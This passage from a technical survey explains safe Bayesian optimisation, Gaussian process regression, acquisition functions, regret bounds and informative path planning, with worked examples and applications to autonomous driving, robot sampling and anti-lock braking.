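# Safe exploration and the search for a maximum under uncertain learned rewards, with applications to autonomous driving

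## The problem and the model of an unknown field

Safe exploration means gathering new data while keeping every trial within safety limits. The problem comes up wherever a machine has to learn by acting in the physical world, such as a quadrotor whose controller needs tuning, a chemical reactor that must never exceed a certain temperature, or a car on a test track. The best setting is not known beforehand and can only be found by trying different settings, a few of which will do damage.

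Most of the methods grew out of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum of an unknown function that takes substantial time or resources to evaluate. It updates a probability model after each trial and uses the model to choose the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces its roots to 1964 and its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when researchers tuned a robot's gait. Engineers now use it routinely, and Google's tuning service Vizier, which uses it, has handled more than 70 million problems. Safe Bayesian optimisation dates from 2015 and reached robotics and control a year later.

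### What the agent has to do

Call whatever does the searching the agent. It picks a point x, which may be a place, a setting or an action, and gets back a reading y = f(x) + noise. The function f is the unknown field: the agent has no formula for it and can learn its values only by measuring. A second function g measures safety, and the agent knows no more about g than about f. It has to find a point where f is as large as possible, subject to

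g(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t = 1, 2, …, T

where h is the safety threshold and T is the number of trials that time and money allow. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, put the typical budget for such expensive problems at anything from ten evaluations to a few thousand. Conventions differ from paper to paper. Some authors shift g so that the threshold is zero, and some minimise a cost where others maximise a performance, but the problem is the same. Quite often g is simply f, and the rule is that performance must never drop below a floor.

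This problem requires every trial to satisfy the limit, whereas constrained optimisation requires only the final answer to satisfy it. Suppose an engineer wants a controller that never overshoots its target by more than some amount. Constrained Bayesian optimisation may test any number of controllers that exceed this amount before finding one that doesn't. This is sensible in a simulator, where a bad trial uses some computing time and provides information, but on a real vehicle a bad trial can cause the accident that the limit was meant to prevent.

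Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between feasibility and safety constraints. A point that breaks a feasibility constraint is of no practical use, but breaking the constraint has no serious consequences. Breaking a safety constraint can wreck the equipment or kill someone. A point can satisfy either kind of constraint while breaking the other. They also allow for a budget of failures, after which the search has to stop. Much of the literature sets that budget at zero, while a limited budget above zero gives a problem somewhere between safe and constrained search.

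With a budget of zero, the agent can begin only if it is given at least one point already known to be safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) states that the agent can find only the best point reachable from its initial safe region, and can learn the limits only up to some accuracy. The agent cannot reach a better optimum on the far side of a dangerous stretch, however long it searches.

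### Three searches in driving

When a car brakes hard, its wheels turn more slowly than the road passes beneath them. Engineers measure this with the slip ratio, which *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025), a description of an autonomous race car, defines as (V − ωR)/V, where V is the car's speed, ω the wheel's rate of rotation and R its radius. A freely rolling wheel has slip 0 and a locked one has slip 1. Grip rises with slip up to a peak and then falls. The race car's anti-lock brakes hold the slip at its optimal value, which requires knowing that value. On an ordinary road it depends on the surface, as Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Exploration-Exploitation Approach to Anti-lock Brake Systems*, and the surface can change from dry asphalt to ice during a stop. Braking too hard locks the wheels, and braking too gently may cause a collision.

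This case is awkward because the best point sits right at the edge of the bad region. *Vehicle Dynamics Control for Simultaneous Optimization of Tire Emissions and Performance* (2025) explains that once a driven wheel slips past the point of peak traction, more slip reduces traction, which lets the wheel spin up faster and slip even more, until the driver loses control. The paper's controller therefore keeps the friction coefficient below 85% of its maximum, giving up some grip for a safety margin.

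Tuning a steering controller is a slower version of the problem. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned three numbers in a controller that keeps a car on a planned path. One lap of the test track gives one noisy measurement of how well a setting follows the path, and nobody knows in advance how the tracking error depends on the three numbers for a particular car. A bad setting can take the car off the track, so they required the middle of the rear axle to stay within 2 metres of the path. A bad setting can also make the car swing from side to side. To detect this, they introduced an artificial 1-metre position error on a straight and required the car to then turn at no more than 0.2 radians per second. They needed both limits because a setting can follow the path closely through the corners and still oscillate on the straight,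 as one of their examples does, so a good score on f is no evidence of a good score on g.

The last case concerns whole manoeuvres. A reward function gives each state, action or trajectory a number for how good it is. In the standard setup, described by Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, the car observes its situation, acts and receives a reward at each step. Learning means finding a policy (a rule from situations to actions) with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Nobody has a formula for good driving, so some researchers estimate the reward from people's judgements. For *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators chose the more ethically appropriate trajectory from each pair. A reward learned this way is uncertain, like any other estimate. *Efficient Multi-Modal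 Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a planner that combines several predicted scores into one reward for each candidate trajectory, and acknowledges that such scores can be noisy.

Here the unknown is what people would really think of a manoeuvre, which is slightly different from the tyre's grip or the tracking error. The agent cannot compute this, but it can compute the learned reward, which estimates it, for a million manoeuvres with very little computation. A bad trial occurs when a manoeuvre ranks first only because its estimate is wrong, and the car then carries it out. How much this harms driving is unclear, but on simulated robots, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found in *Goodhart in the Planner* that searching harder for actions with a high learned reward cut the true return by up to 76%.

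### Gaussian process regression

Without some assumption about how values at different settings are related, a reading at one setting gives no information about the setting next to it, and any untried setting might make the car crash. The agent needs a model that can use a few readings to predict the values at all other settings, with a reliable estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. This model is usually a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of Bayesian optimisation on real hardware, and only one used a different model.

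Before any measurement, the model treats the value f(x) at each point x as a random number with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, say with mean 0 and variance 1. The values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, so learning one of them changes the probabilities for the rest. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give this definition of a Gaussian process in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on the subject. The distribution before any data is called the prior. A prior mean of zero is less arbitrary than it may look, because engineers normally rescale their readings to average zero. Only three of the 110 hardware studies reported a prior mean that was neither zero nor constant.

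The kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the values at two points go together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of f before any data, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which f can change much. With s² = ℓ = 1, the correlation between values of f is 0.61 at points one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. This kernel assumes that f is very smooth. The Matérn family, which Menn and colleagues used for their car, works the same way but allows rougher functions.

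The readings also contain noise, with variance σₙ². The distinction between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty matters throughout safe exploration. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more observations can reduce it. Irreducible uncertainty comes from whatever varies between identical trials, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The model adds the two variances, so if σ²(x) is the remaining variance of f(x), the next reading at x has variance σ²(x) + σₙ². Driving the same lap repeatedly shrinks σ²(x) but does not change σₙ².

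Now some data arrives. One can picture the update as drawing a vast number of random functions from the prior and throwing out those that do not fit the readings. No computer has to do this, because for Gaussian distributions the answer has an exact formula. Let y be the list of n readings, K the n × n table of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each measured point, and I the identity matrix. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has at every x the mean and variance

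μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The predicted value μ(x) is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is the prior variance, k(x, x), minus an amount that depends on how informative the measured points are about the field at x.

The readings y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. So the agent can calculate, before running a trial, exactly how much that trial will reduce its uncertainty at any point, whatever the result. Acquisition functions, the scores used to choose where to measure next, rely heavily on this. But the variance formula takes s², ℓ and σₙ² as given. In practice people often estimate them from the same readings, and then a surprising result can change the error bars.

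The length scale matters most here. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that a short length scale lets the function vary rapidly and a long one forces it to be smooth. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at wrong values and let the other parameters adjust. With a length scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function bent sharply between two neighbouring readings that differed only by noise. With a length scale of 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real variation as noise. Both models fit the data to some degree, but an agent on a test track would reach very different conclusions about how far it could safely move depending on which one it used.

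### One measurement, worked through

A single reading is enough to see the machinery run. Take the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and variance 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and one measurement of 0.8 at x = 0. The table K has a single entry, 1, so the matrix to invert is just the number 1.01, and the formulas shrink to

μ(x) = 0.8 k(x, 0) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01

| x | Kernel value k(x, 0) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
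|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

At x = 0 the mean is slightly below the measured value, because the prior pulls it towards zero. The standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.10, about the size of the noise. One unit away, the mean is still 61% of its value at x = 0, but the standard deviation is only a fifth below its prior value of 1. The mean is proportional to the kernel value, while the reduction in variance is proportional to its square, so confidence fades faster with distance than the prediction does. By x = 2 the measurement has almost no effect.

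Points near a measurement are better known because the kernel makes their values rise and fall with the value at the measured point. Far from the data, both the mean and the variance return to their prior values, so the error bars stop growing (Gramacy, *Surrogates*, chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*).

The assumed length scale determines how far a reading's influence extends. With a length scale of 3, the same reading would give an estimate of 0.75 ± 0.34 at x = 1, and with 0.3 it would give 0.00 ± 1.00. We cannot tell from one measurement which length scale is right.

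### Exploring, exploiting and regret

After its first reading, the agent can exploit, by measuring where it expects a good result, or explore, by measuring where it knows little. In the example the highest predicted value is at x = 0, so an agent that only exploits will measure there again. A hundred readings at x = 0 would cut the standard deviation there from 0.10 to 0.01, but at x = 1 only from 0.797 to 0.795. Because repeated readings at x = 0 give almost no information about neighbouring points, the agent will never find out whether the function is higher at x = 2.

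Regret measures that loss as the true value of the best available choice minus the true value of the choice made. If f is 0.8 at x = 0 and peaks at 1.5 at x = 2, every trial at x = 0 has a regret of 0.7. The agent cannot calculate regret because it does not know f, but researchers can in a simulation where they wrote f themselves, and they use it to compare methods. In a safe search, the best available choice should exclude any peak the agent had no safe way to reach, since it would be unfair to penalize the agent for missing it.

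A safety limit also makes large exploratory steps risky. Suppose that in the example f is also the safety function and must stay above zero. Under the posterior, a jump from x = 0 to x = 1 has a 27% chance of breaking the limit, and a jump to x = 2 has a 46% chance. A step to x = 0.3 has a chance of about 0.7%. If f stays above zero there, the new reading lowers the uncertainty a little further out, and the agent can consider another step.

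## Rules for choosing where to measure next

After a single reading of 0.8 at x = 0, the agent in the running example has a predicted value and a standard deviation for every point. An acquisition function combines these into a score for each point, and the agent measures next where the score is highest. Scoring a point takes a fraction of a second, while a trial may take a whole lap of a test track, so the agent can score thousands of points before each trial.

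Two simple scores don't work well. If the agent always measures where the predicted value is highest, it stays at x = 0. If it always measures where the standard deviation is highest, it learns the whole function quite efficiently. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that this rule collects at least 63% of the information that the best possible set of points would provide. But it measures bad regions as often as good ones, and the values it measures don't affect where it measures next.

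The scores that people use in practice combine the two numbers. Stenger and colleagues sort these scores into four families: optimistic, improvement-based, information-based, and Thompson sampling.

### Upper confidence bound

The optimistic score is the upper of the two confidence bounds:

a(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

With β = 2, the upper bounds in the running example are about 0.99, 2.08 and 2.09 at x = 0, 1 and 2. If those are the only three candidates, the agent measures at x = 2, which has the highest upper bound and is also where it knows least. The measurement will either find a high value or lower the upper bound so much that the agent will not choose that point again. At x = 0, the agent is already fairly sure that the value is below 0.99, so it has little to gain by measuring there.

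The choice of β strongly affects where the agent measures next. With β below 0.45 the agent stays at x = 0, between 0.45 and 1.93 it moves to x = 1, and only above 1.93 does it go to x = 2. If it could measure anywhere on the line, then with β = 2 it would choose about x = 1.4, where the upper bound is 2.15. The score does not account for the danger of a jump to x = 2, so safe algorithms apply scores like this one only to points they have already certified as safe.

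### Expected improvement

Jonas Močkus proposed this score in 1974. Let m be the best value found so far. A new point is useful only if its value is above m, and then it is useful by the amount of the difference. The score is the average of that gain, counting every outcome below m as zero:

a(x) = E[max(f(x) − m, 0)] = (μ(x) − m)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − m)/σ(x)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty, so there is no β to set. Taking m = 0.79, the predicted value at x = 0, the scores at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.04, 0.19 and 0.14. The agent goes to x = 1, a more cautious choice than that of the upper-confidence rule.

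The score has to include the size of the gain. An older rule uses only the probability of beating m, which is 50%, 35% and 24% at the three points. An agent following this rule would stay at x = 0, where the probability is highest but any gain would be tiny.

The standard formula assumes exact readings, but when readings are noisy, nobody knows the best value so far. Stenger and colleagues advise against the formula for noisy problems, although they concede that its popularity in robotics suggests it may often work fine. For problems with many settings and little noise, they recommend a newer variant that uses the logarithm of the score. Far from the promising region, the ordinary score is so close to zero that a numerical search for its maximum has no slope to follow, and taking the logarithm restores one.

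### Thompson sampling

Here the agent draws one random function from the posterior, finds where that function is highest, and measures there. The probability that it tries a point therefore equals the probability that the point is the best one, given the data so far. In the example these probabilities are 58% for x = 0, 26% for x = 1 and 16% for x = 2. The agent will probably stay at x = 0 on any given trial, but it will soon try another point. There is again no β to tune. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports that this rule's regret is of the same order as that of the upper-confidence rule.

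### Information about the maximum

The last family of rules rates a possible reading by how much it would reveal about the maximum. Early versions measured information about the maximum's location, which requires approximations that take a lot of computation, especially when there are many settings. Wang and Jegelka (2017), in *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization*, instead measured information about the maximum value, y*, which is a single number however many settings there are and takes far less computation to work with.

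The score is the information gain about y* from a reading y at x. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is larger the more spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ it equals log(σ√(2πe)). Calculating directly how each possible reading would change the entropy of y* is difficult. Luckily the relationship is symmetric, and on average a reading reveals as much about the maximum as the maximum would reveal about the reading. So the agent can compute

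a(x) = H(y) − E[H(y | y*)]

The first term is the entropy of the next reading as things stand. The second is the entropy it would still have, on average, if somebody told the agent the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1.5. Then f(x) cannot be above 1.5 anywhere, and the bell curve at each point loses whatever part of it lay higher. With z = (y* − μ(x))/σ(x), this cut-off Gaussian has entropy

log(σ(x)√(2πe) Φ(z)) − zφ(z)/(2Φ(z))

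Subtracting it from the entropy of the full Gaussian cancels the log(σ(x)√(2πe)), which leaves

a(x) = average over y* of [ zφ(z)/(2Φ(z)) − log Φ(z) ]

The score is high where the maximum would cut off a large part of the curve, in other words where the value at x might well be the maximum. (The formula is an approximation when there is noise, since a noisy reading can come out above the true maximum.)

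The agent doesn't know the maximum y*, so it averages over plausible values, which it can get by drawing random functions from the posterior and taking the maximum of each. Wang and Jegelka also give a faster method that treats the function's values at different points as independent. This method tends to overestimate the maximum. They prefer that to underestimating it, because regret still shrinks to zero with overestimates but may not with underestimates.

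For y* = 1.5 the scores at the three points are 0.00, 0.23 and 0.20, so the agent goes to x = 1. For y* = 2.5 it would go to x = 2. Wang and Jegelka proved that with a single sampled y*, the method always picks the same point as the upper-confidence rule with β set to the smallest z among the candidates, which is 1.28 for y* = 1.5. So the method roughly sets β from the model's estimate of the maximum. With several samples, the two rules are not equivalent.

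| Score | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.99 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| Expected improvement | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Thompson sampling, probability of choosing the point | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Max-value entropy search, y* = 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

It isn't clear which rule is best in practice. On a benchmark of ten simulated controllers that Stenger and colleagues cite, expected improvement and max-value entropy search did about equally well, and the upper confidence bound did slightly worse. Other comparisons each cover one application and don't agree. For noisy problems with few settings, which include most tuning on a real vehicle, Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with max-value entropy search, but they don't present this as a firm conclusion.

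### Why regret shrinks

The upper-confidence rule has a guarantee that made it the standard for theoretical work. Srinivas and colleagues bounded the cumulative regret R_T, which is the sum of the regrets of the first T trials. Take a finite set of candidates, |D| in number, let δ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept, and let β grow slowly with the trial number t:

βₜ² = 2 log(|D| t² π² / 6δ)

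(They write β for the square of the multiplier used here.) Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

R_T ≤ β_T √(C T γ_T), where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σₙ²)

The quantity γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that any T readings could reduce the uncertainty about f:

γ_T = the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/σₙ²) over all choices of T points

K is the table of kernel values between the chosen points. In the running example, the first reading gave 2.31 units of information. A second reading at x = 0 would add only 0.34, because it mostly repeats the first, while one at x = 2 would add 2.30.

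The proof relies on the formula for β, which ensures that, with probability 1 − δ, the true function lies between the confidence bounds at every candidate and on every trial. The agent picks the point x with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the upper bound at the true best point, which is at least as high as the true maximum. The true value at x is no lower than the lower bound there, so the regret on that trial is at most the gap between the two bounds, 2βσ(x). The agent can therefore make a big mistake only where it is very uncertain. A reading there gives a lot of information, and the total available is only γ_T, so there cannot be many big mistakes.

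Dividing by T gives the average regret per trial, which is at most β_T√(Cγ_T/T). β_T grows slowly, and the average goes to zero as long as β_T²γ_T grows more slowly than T. With the squared-exponential kernel and d settings, γ_T grows only like (log T)^(d+1). For the rougher functions of the Matérn family, it grows like a power of T with an exponent below one. Growth is slow in both cases because values at neighbouring points are related, so later readings add less and less new information. If all the points in a large domain were independent, each new point would add as much information as the last and the bound would never shrink.

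The bound on regret is too loose to be useful with a budget of 100 laps. For the three points of the running example, with δ = 0.1, the bound on regret per trial is about 2.3 after 100 trials, 0.38 after 10,000 and 0.05 after a million. The values of f have a standard deviation of 1, so an agent choosing at random would typically lose less than 2.3 per trial. Actual performance is usually far better than the bound.

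The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The function must be a random draw from the Gaussian process that the agent uses, with the right kernel and noise variance, and must stay the same throughout. The noise must be Gaussian and independent across trials, and the agent must find the true maximum of the score each time. If the candidates form a continuous range, the function must also be smooth enough, which rules out the roughest Matérn kernels.

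Srinivas and colleagues proved a second version for any fixed function whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, stays below a known limit B. This sounds much more realistic, since nobody thinks that a car's tracking error is a random draw from anything. The price is a much larger β:

βₜ² = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

With B = 1, an information gain of 10 and δ = 0.1, the confidence bounds on the hundredth trial would lie almost 1,000 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Regret then grows like γ_T√T, so the regret bound is informative only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. Later work has improved the logarithmic factors.

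Practitioners use much smaller values of β. In a test with 1,000 candidate points and 1,000 trials, the formula for the first version makes β rise from 4.4 to 6.9. Srinivas and colleagues found that their algorithm worked better when they divided β² by five, which lowers β to between 2.0 and 3.1. They also compared it with the older rules on synthetic functions and real data. One task was to find the most congested point of a Californian highway, Interstate 880 South, from the readings of 357 sensors. The upper-confidence rule did at least as well as the others in every comparison, but expected improvement matched it on the temperature data, and the probability-of-improvement rule matched it on the traffic data. Stenger and colleagues also warn that the theoretical β can cause too much exploration, and they find that most people now use a fixed value.

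### When the agent has to travel

All of these rules assume that every point takes the same effort to measure, and they account for only the next trial. A robot that moves through the field has to drive to x = 2 before it can measure there, and it automatically takes readings along the way. A point with a slightly lower score may be better if it lies on the route to several other good ones.

*Information-Guided Robotic Maximum Seek-and-Sample in Partially Observable Continuous Environments* (Flaspohler, Preston et al., 2019) describes the maximum seek-and-sample problem, in which a robot must find the highest point of an unknown field, such as the source of an oil spill, and collect as many samples there as it can before its travel budget runs out. A sample scores one if it lies within a distance ε of the true maximum and zero otherwise. This is harsher than regret, since samples at a separate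 peak score zero even if that peak is nearly as high.

They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a general model for acting without seeing the whole situation. The state consists of the robot's position, which it knows, and the entire field, which it doesn't. Its actions are short paths, and its observations are the noisy readings it takes along them. The belief b is the robot's probability distribution over what the field might be, together with its position. With h actions left, the value of a belief is

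V_h(b) = max over actions a of { E[R(b, a)] + η E[V_(h−1)(b′)] }

where R is the reward, b′ is the belief after the new readings, and η is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Exploration needs no separate bonus here. A path that reveals where the peak is leads to a better belief b′, and the second term already includes the benefit.

No computer can solve this equation exactly. The belief covers all possible functions, the readings can take infinitely many values, and at the start almost every path has an expected reward near zero because the robot does not know where the peak is. Flaspohler and colleagues' planner, PLUMES, handles each difficulty with a different tool.

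A Gaussian process represents the belief about the field and is updated with the usual formulas after each reading. To plan ahead, a tree search starts from the current belief, simulates the robot taking one of its short paths, draws simulated readings from the Gaussian process, updates a copy of the model with them, simulates another path from there, and so on. In the main simulated experiments, the search looked five paths ahead and generated 250 such futures before each decision. It tries paths that have scored well so far more often, but also tries some that it has rarely explored. Because no two simulated readings are ever exactly equal, the tree would branch endlessly without a limit. PLUMES therefore limits the number of branches at each point and raises the limit slowly as the search returns there. The robot then drives the first path that the search visited most often, takes real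 readings, and repeats the process.

PLUMES replaces the true reward, which is nearly flat, with the information that a sample would give about the maximum value. It measures this with Wang and Jegelka's score, which is the entropy of the next reading minus the average entropy that reading would have if the maximum were known. Early on, the sampled maxima are spread over a wide range, and the reward is high wherever the robot is uncertain. As the robot takes more readings, the sampled maxima converge on the true maximum, and the reward outside the peak goes to zero.

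This design has two weak points. First, it adds up the rewards for a path's separate samples, although neighbouring samples partly repeat one another. In the simulations they were 0.5 metres apart in a field with a length scale of 1 metre, so their values had a correlation of 0.88. Second, the proof that the search approaches optimal decisions, given enough imagined futures, applies to whatever reward the search maximises, so only experiments can support the claim that gathering information about the maximum also leads to the most samples at the peak.

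### Trials in simulation and on a reef

Flaspohler and colleagues compared PLUMES with three other planners. One also used tree search, but with the upper confidence bound as its reward. Another used the same bound and looked only one path ahead. The third sent the robot back and forth over the whole area. In the open simulations, the field was 10 metres square and the robot could travel 200 metres, sampling every half metre, so it took about 400 samples. The table gives the median number of samples taken close to the true peak.

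| Setting | PLUMES | Tree search, upper-confidence reward | One path ahead, upper-confidence reward | Back-and-forth survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, 50 simulations | 199 | 171 | 148 | 27 |
| Field with 12 obstacles, 50 simulations | 206 | 115 | 86 | not run |
| Car mapping a cluttered building, 5 simulations | 159 | 52 | 42 | not run |
| Coral reef, 1 trial each | 524 | not run | not run | 63 |

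The medians don't show the full difference: in the open field, PLUMES rarely collected fewer than 50 useful samples, while the upper-confidence planners did so fairly often. PLUMES's advantage was statistically significant in both sets of 50 simulations. The test closest to driving used a simulated car that had to steer along curves and build its own map of the obstacles with a laser scanner, but there were only five runs.

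In the open simulations, all four planners located the peak with similar accuracy, with median errors between 0.21 and 0.33 metres. The planner with tree search and the upper-confidence reward had therefore typically located the peak, yet it still spent much of its time elsewhere. This happens because σ(x) shrinks everywhere as the robot learns the field, so μ(x) + βσ(x) approaches f(x) and every high area keeps giving a high reward indefinitely. This does no harm in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where the agent jumps straight to the highest-scoring point. But a travelling robot adds up rewards along its path, and touring several nearby high areas can give a larger total reward than crossing low ground to reach the highest one.

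Suppose the robot knows of two peaks, with estimated rewards of 1.5 and 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 at each. With β = 2, the upper-confidence reward is 1.7 at the higher peak and 1.4 at the lower one, so the robot has little reason to leave the lower peak. For a sampled maximum of 1.55, the information reward is 0.50 at the higher peak and 0.002 at the lower one.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the upper-confidence planners. Flaspohler and colleagues used a schedule from regret theory to avoid tuning β by hand, and these schedules tend to lead to too much exploration. They also paired the upper-confidence reward with an older tree search, which simulates only the most likely reading at each step. Some of the gap may come from the search rather than the reward.

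In the field test, a one-metre autonomous boat had to find the shallowest coral head in a 50-by-50-metre area of the Bellairs Fringing Reef in Barbados. It measured depth by sonar once per second and could travel 1,000 metres, which took about 45 minutes. PLUMES picked the coral head that a dense survey had also identified as the shallowest. Its location estimate was off by 1.78 metres, against 8.75 metres for the back-and-forth survey. It coped with waves and a noisy sensor, with noise equal to 26% on the paper's scale. However, each planner had only one run, and "close to the peak" meant within 10 metres, a circle that could cover an eighth of the site. The researchers had also fitted the kernel to data from the dense survey the day before, which a robot visiting a site for the first time would not have.

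### Fields that change over time

Unlike the reef, many fields change over time. A plume of hot water from the sea floor moves with the tide, and the grip of a road changes with the rain. The usual solution is to include time in the kernel, so that the robot relies less on older readings. Flaspohler and colleagues showed in a simulated example that PLUMES can then follow a maximum that moves from one side of the field to the other, dividing its reward between the two possible sites in the meantime.

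Three years later, the same group reported two difficulties with using PLUMES in changing fields, in *Robotic Planning under Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Environments for Expeditionary Science* (Preston, Michel and colleagues, 2022). The robot has to learn how the field changes while relying on that knowledge to plan, and looking many short paths ahead takes too much computation to do in real time. For a deep-sea expedition in the Gulf of California in November 2021, the group replaced the general-purpose kernel with a simplified physical model of how plumes rise and drift. Instead of building routes from short paths, they used an optimiser to adjust the size of back-and-forth patterns for the underwater vehicle *Sentry*. They expected this to work better at sea, but they report no direct comparison with PLUMES.

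Regret theory has to lower its ambitions too. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, use a model in which the field at each step is mostly the old field plus a little of a new, independent one:

fₜ₊₁(x) = √(1 − ε) fₜ(x) + √ε gₜ₊₁(x)

where ε is the drift rate and g is a fresh random function at each step. The effect is to multiply the kernel by (1 − ε)^(n/2) for readings n steps apart. With ε = 0.05, the agent's estimate at x = 0 in the running example would fade from 0.79 ± 0.10 to 0.61 ± 0.64 within ten steps. Under steady drift like this, regret per trial generally can't go to zero, because the agent is always working from partly outdated information. The best that one can hope for is a low average. For the squared-exponential kernel, Mandl and Kekkonen prove a bound that grows like the fourth root of ε,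 apart from logarithmic factors, so the field would have to drift about sixteen times more slowly to halve it.

They also show that β does not have to grow when the field drifts. In a fixed field, β grows to keep the agent from ever becoming wrongly certain about a point. In a drifting field, old readings become less informative over time, so uncertainty rises again even if β stays constant. *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) similarly uses the maximum information gain to bound the regret of the upper-confidence rule for other patterns of change over time.

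More data can even hurt when the field drifts, because the computing time for a Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of readings and the field keeps changing during the computation. Bardou and Thiran (2025), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization Without a Metronome*, derived the first regret bound that accounts for the varying time between measurements, and used it to recommend how many readings to keep and when to drop stale ones.

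Several recent planners tackle the problems that the PLUMES group ran into. In *Multi-Robot Allocation for Information Gathering in Non-Uniform Spatiotemporal Environments*, Naveed, Lee and Panagou (2025) address learning the model during the mission. They point out that one part of a field may change faster than another, so a single set of length scales will be wrong somewhere. Their robots first learn how quickly the field varies over distance in each region, then divide the regions among themselves according to the current uncertainty and keep refining their estimates of how fast each region changes. *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) also lets information go stale at different speeds in different places, and adds a guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles.

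Other methods plan further ahead. According to *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (2026), even some planners that choose several points at once predict the change in uncertainty only one step at a time, so they ignore what earlier samples on a route will have revealed. The paper's planner includes those samples in its optimisation, as the PLUMES tree search does by simulation, and replans as new data comes in.

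Sudha, Popović and Coates (2026), in *MPPI-based Informative Trajectory Planning for Search and Capture of Drifting Targets*, planned routes without a tree or a Gaussian process. Their boat collects floating litter, which they assume drifts at 2 to 4% of the wind speed. It keeps a grid in which each cell's uncertainty score is zero while the camera can see the cell and rises steadily towards one afterwards. To choose a route, the boat simulates hundreds of randomly varied steering sequences and scores each for the high-uncertainty cells it would revisit and the litter it would approach. It then averages the sequences, giving the best ones much more weight. This takes little enough computation to repeat continuously while looking far ahead. In simulation the boat captured up to 18% more targets than the strongest alternative, and the team also ran it on real water.

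In *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a Gaussian process on a fixed grid, where a filter raises the uncertainty of every cell as time passes. Each robot keeps its own map and sends the others a fixed-size summary instead of its raw readings. It makes cautious assumptions when merging the summaries it receives, because two robots may have learned the same thing from the same source. The outdoor test used two drones to search a field of more than 7,000 square metres.

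## Extremum seeking and dual control, with emergency braking as the case

A car braking hard from 20 m/s (45 mph) stops in two or three seconds, and in that time its brakes have to find the slip ratio that gives the most grip. This leaves little time to model grip as an arbitrary function of slip. Control engineers have two quicker approaches, extremum seeking and dual control. Extremum seeking climbs the local slope without a model. Dual control can assume a formula for the function and learn the few unknown numbers in it.

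### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking makes the input oscillate slightly and checks whether the output rises and falls with it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Control of Exploration and Exploitation for Auto-Optimisation Control with Active Learning*, trace early versions back to 1922. If û is the controller's current guess at the best input, it applies

u(t) = û + a sin(ωt)

where a is a small amplitude and ω sets the speed of the oscillation. For a smooth function f, the output is then roughly

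y(t) = f(û) + a f′(û) sin(ωt)

Below the peak the output rises when the input rises, and above the peak it falls. To measure the slope, the controller filters out the constant part f(û), multiplies what remains by sin(ωt), and averages over whole cycles. Since sin² averages one half, the result is a f′(û)/2. The controller moves û uphill at a speed proportional to this number, so it slows down as the slope flattens and settles where the slope is zero.

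*A Human-optimized Model Predictive Control Scheme and Extremum Seeking Parameter Estimator* (De Vries, van Kampen and Salazar, 2024) presents such a system for an electric endurance race car, whose tyres change considerably during a race. A fast inner controller makes the wheels follow the oscillating slip, and an accelerometer measures the effect. Because the wheels and sensors respond with a delay, the system multiplies the acceleration by the measured slip, which has the same delay, rather than the commanded slip. The oscillation is especially useful on a race car because downforce, the air pressure that pushes the car onto the road, falls as the car slows. Some older methods only check whether the deceleration is dropping, so they cannot distinguish a loss of downforce from a badly chosen slip.

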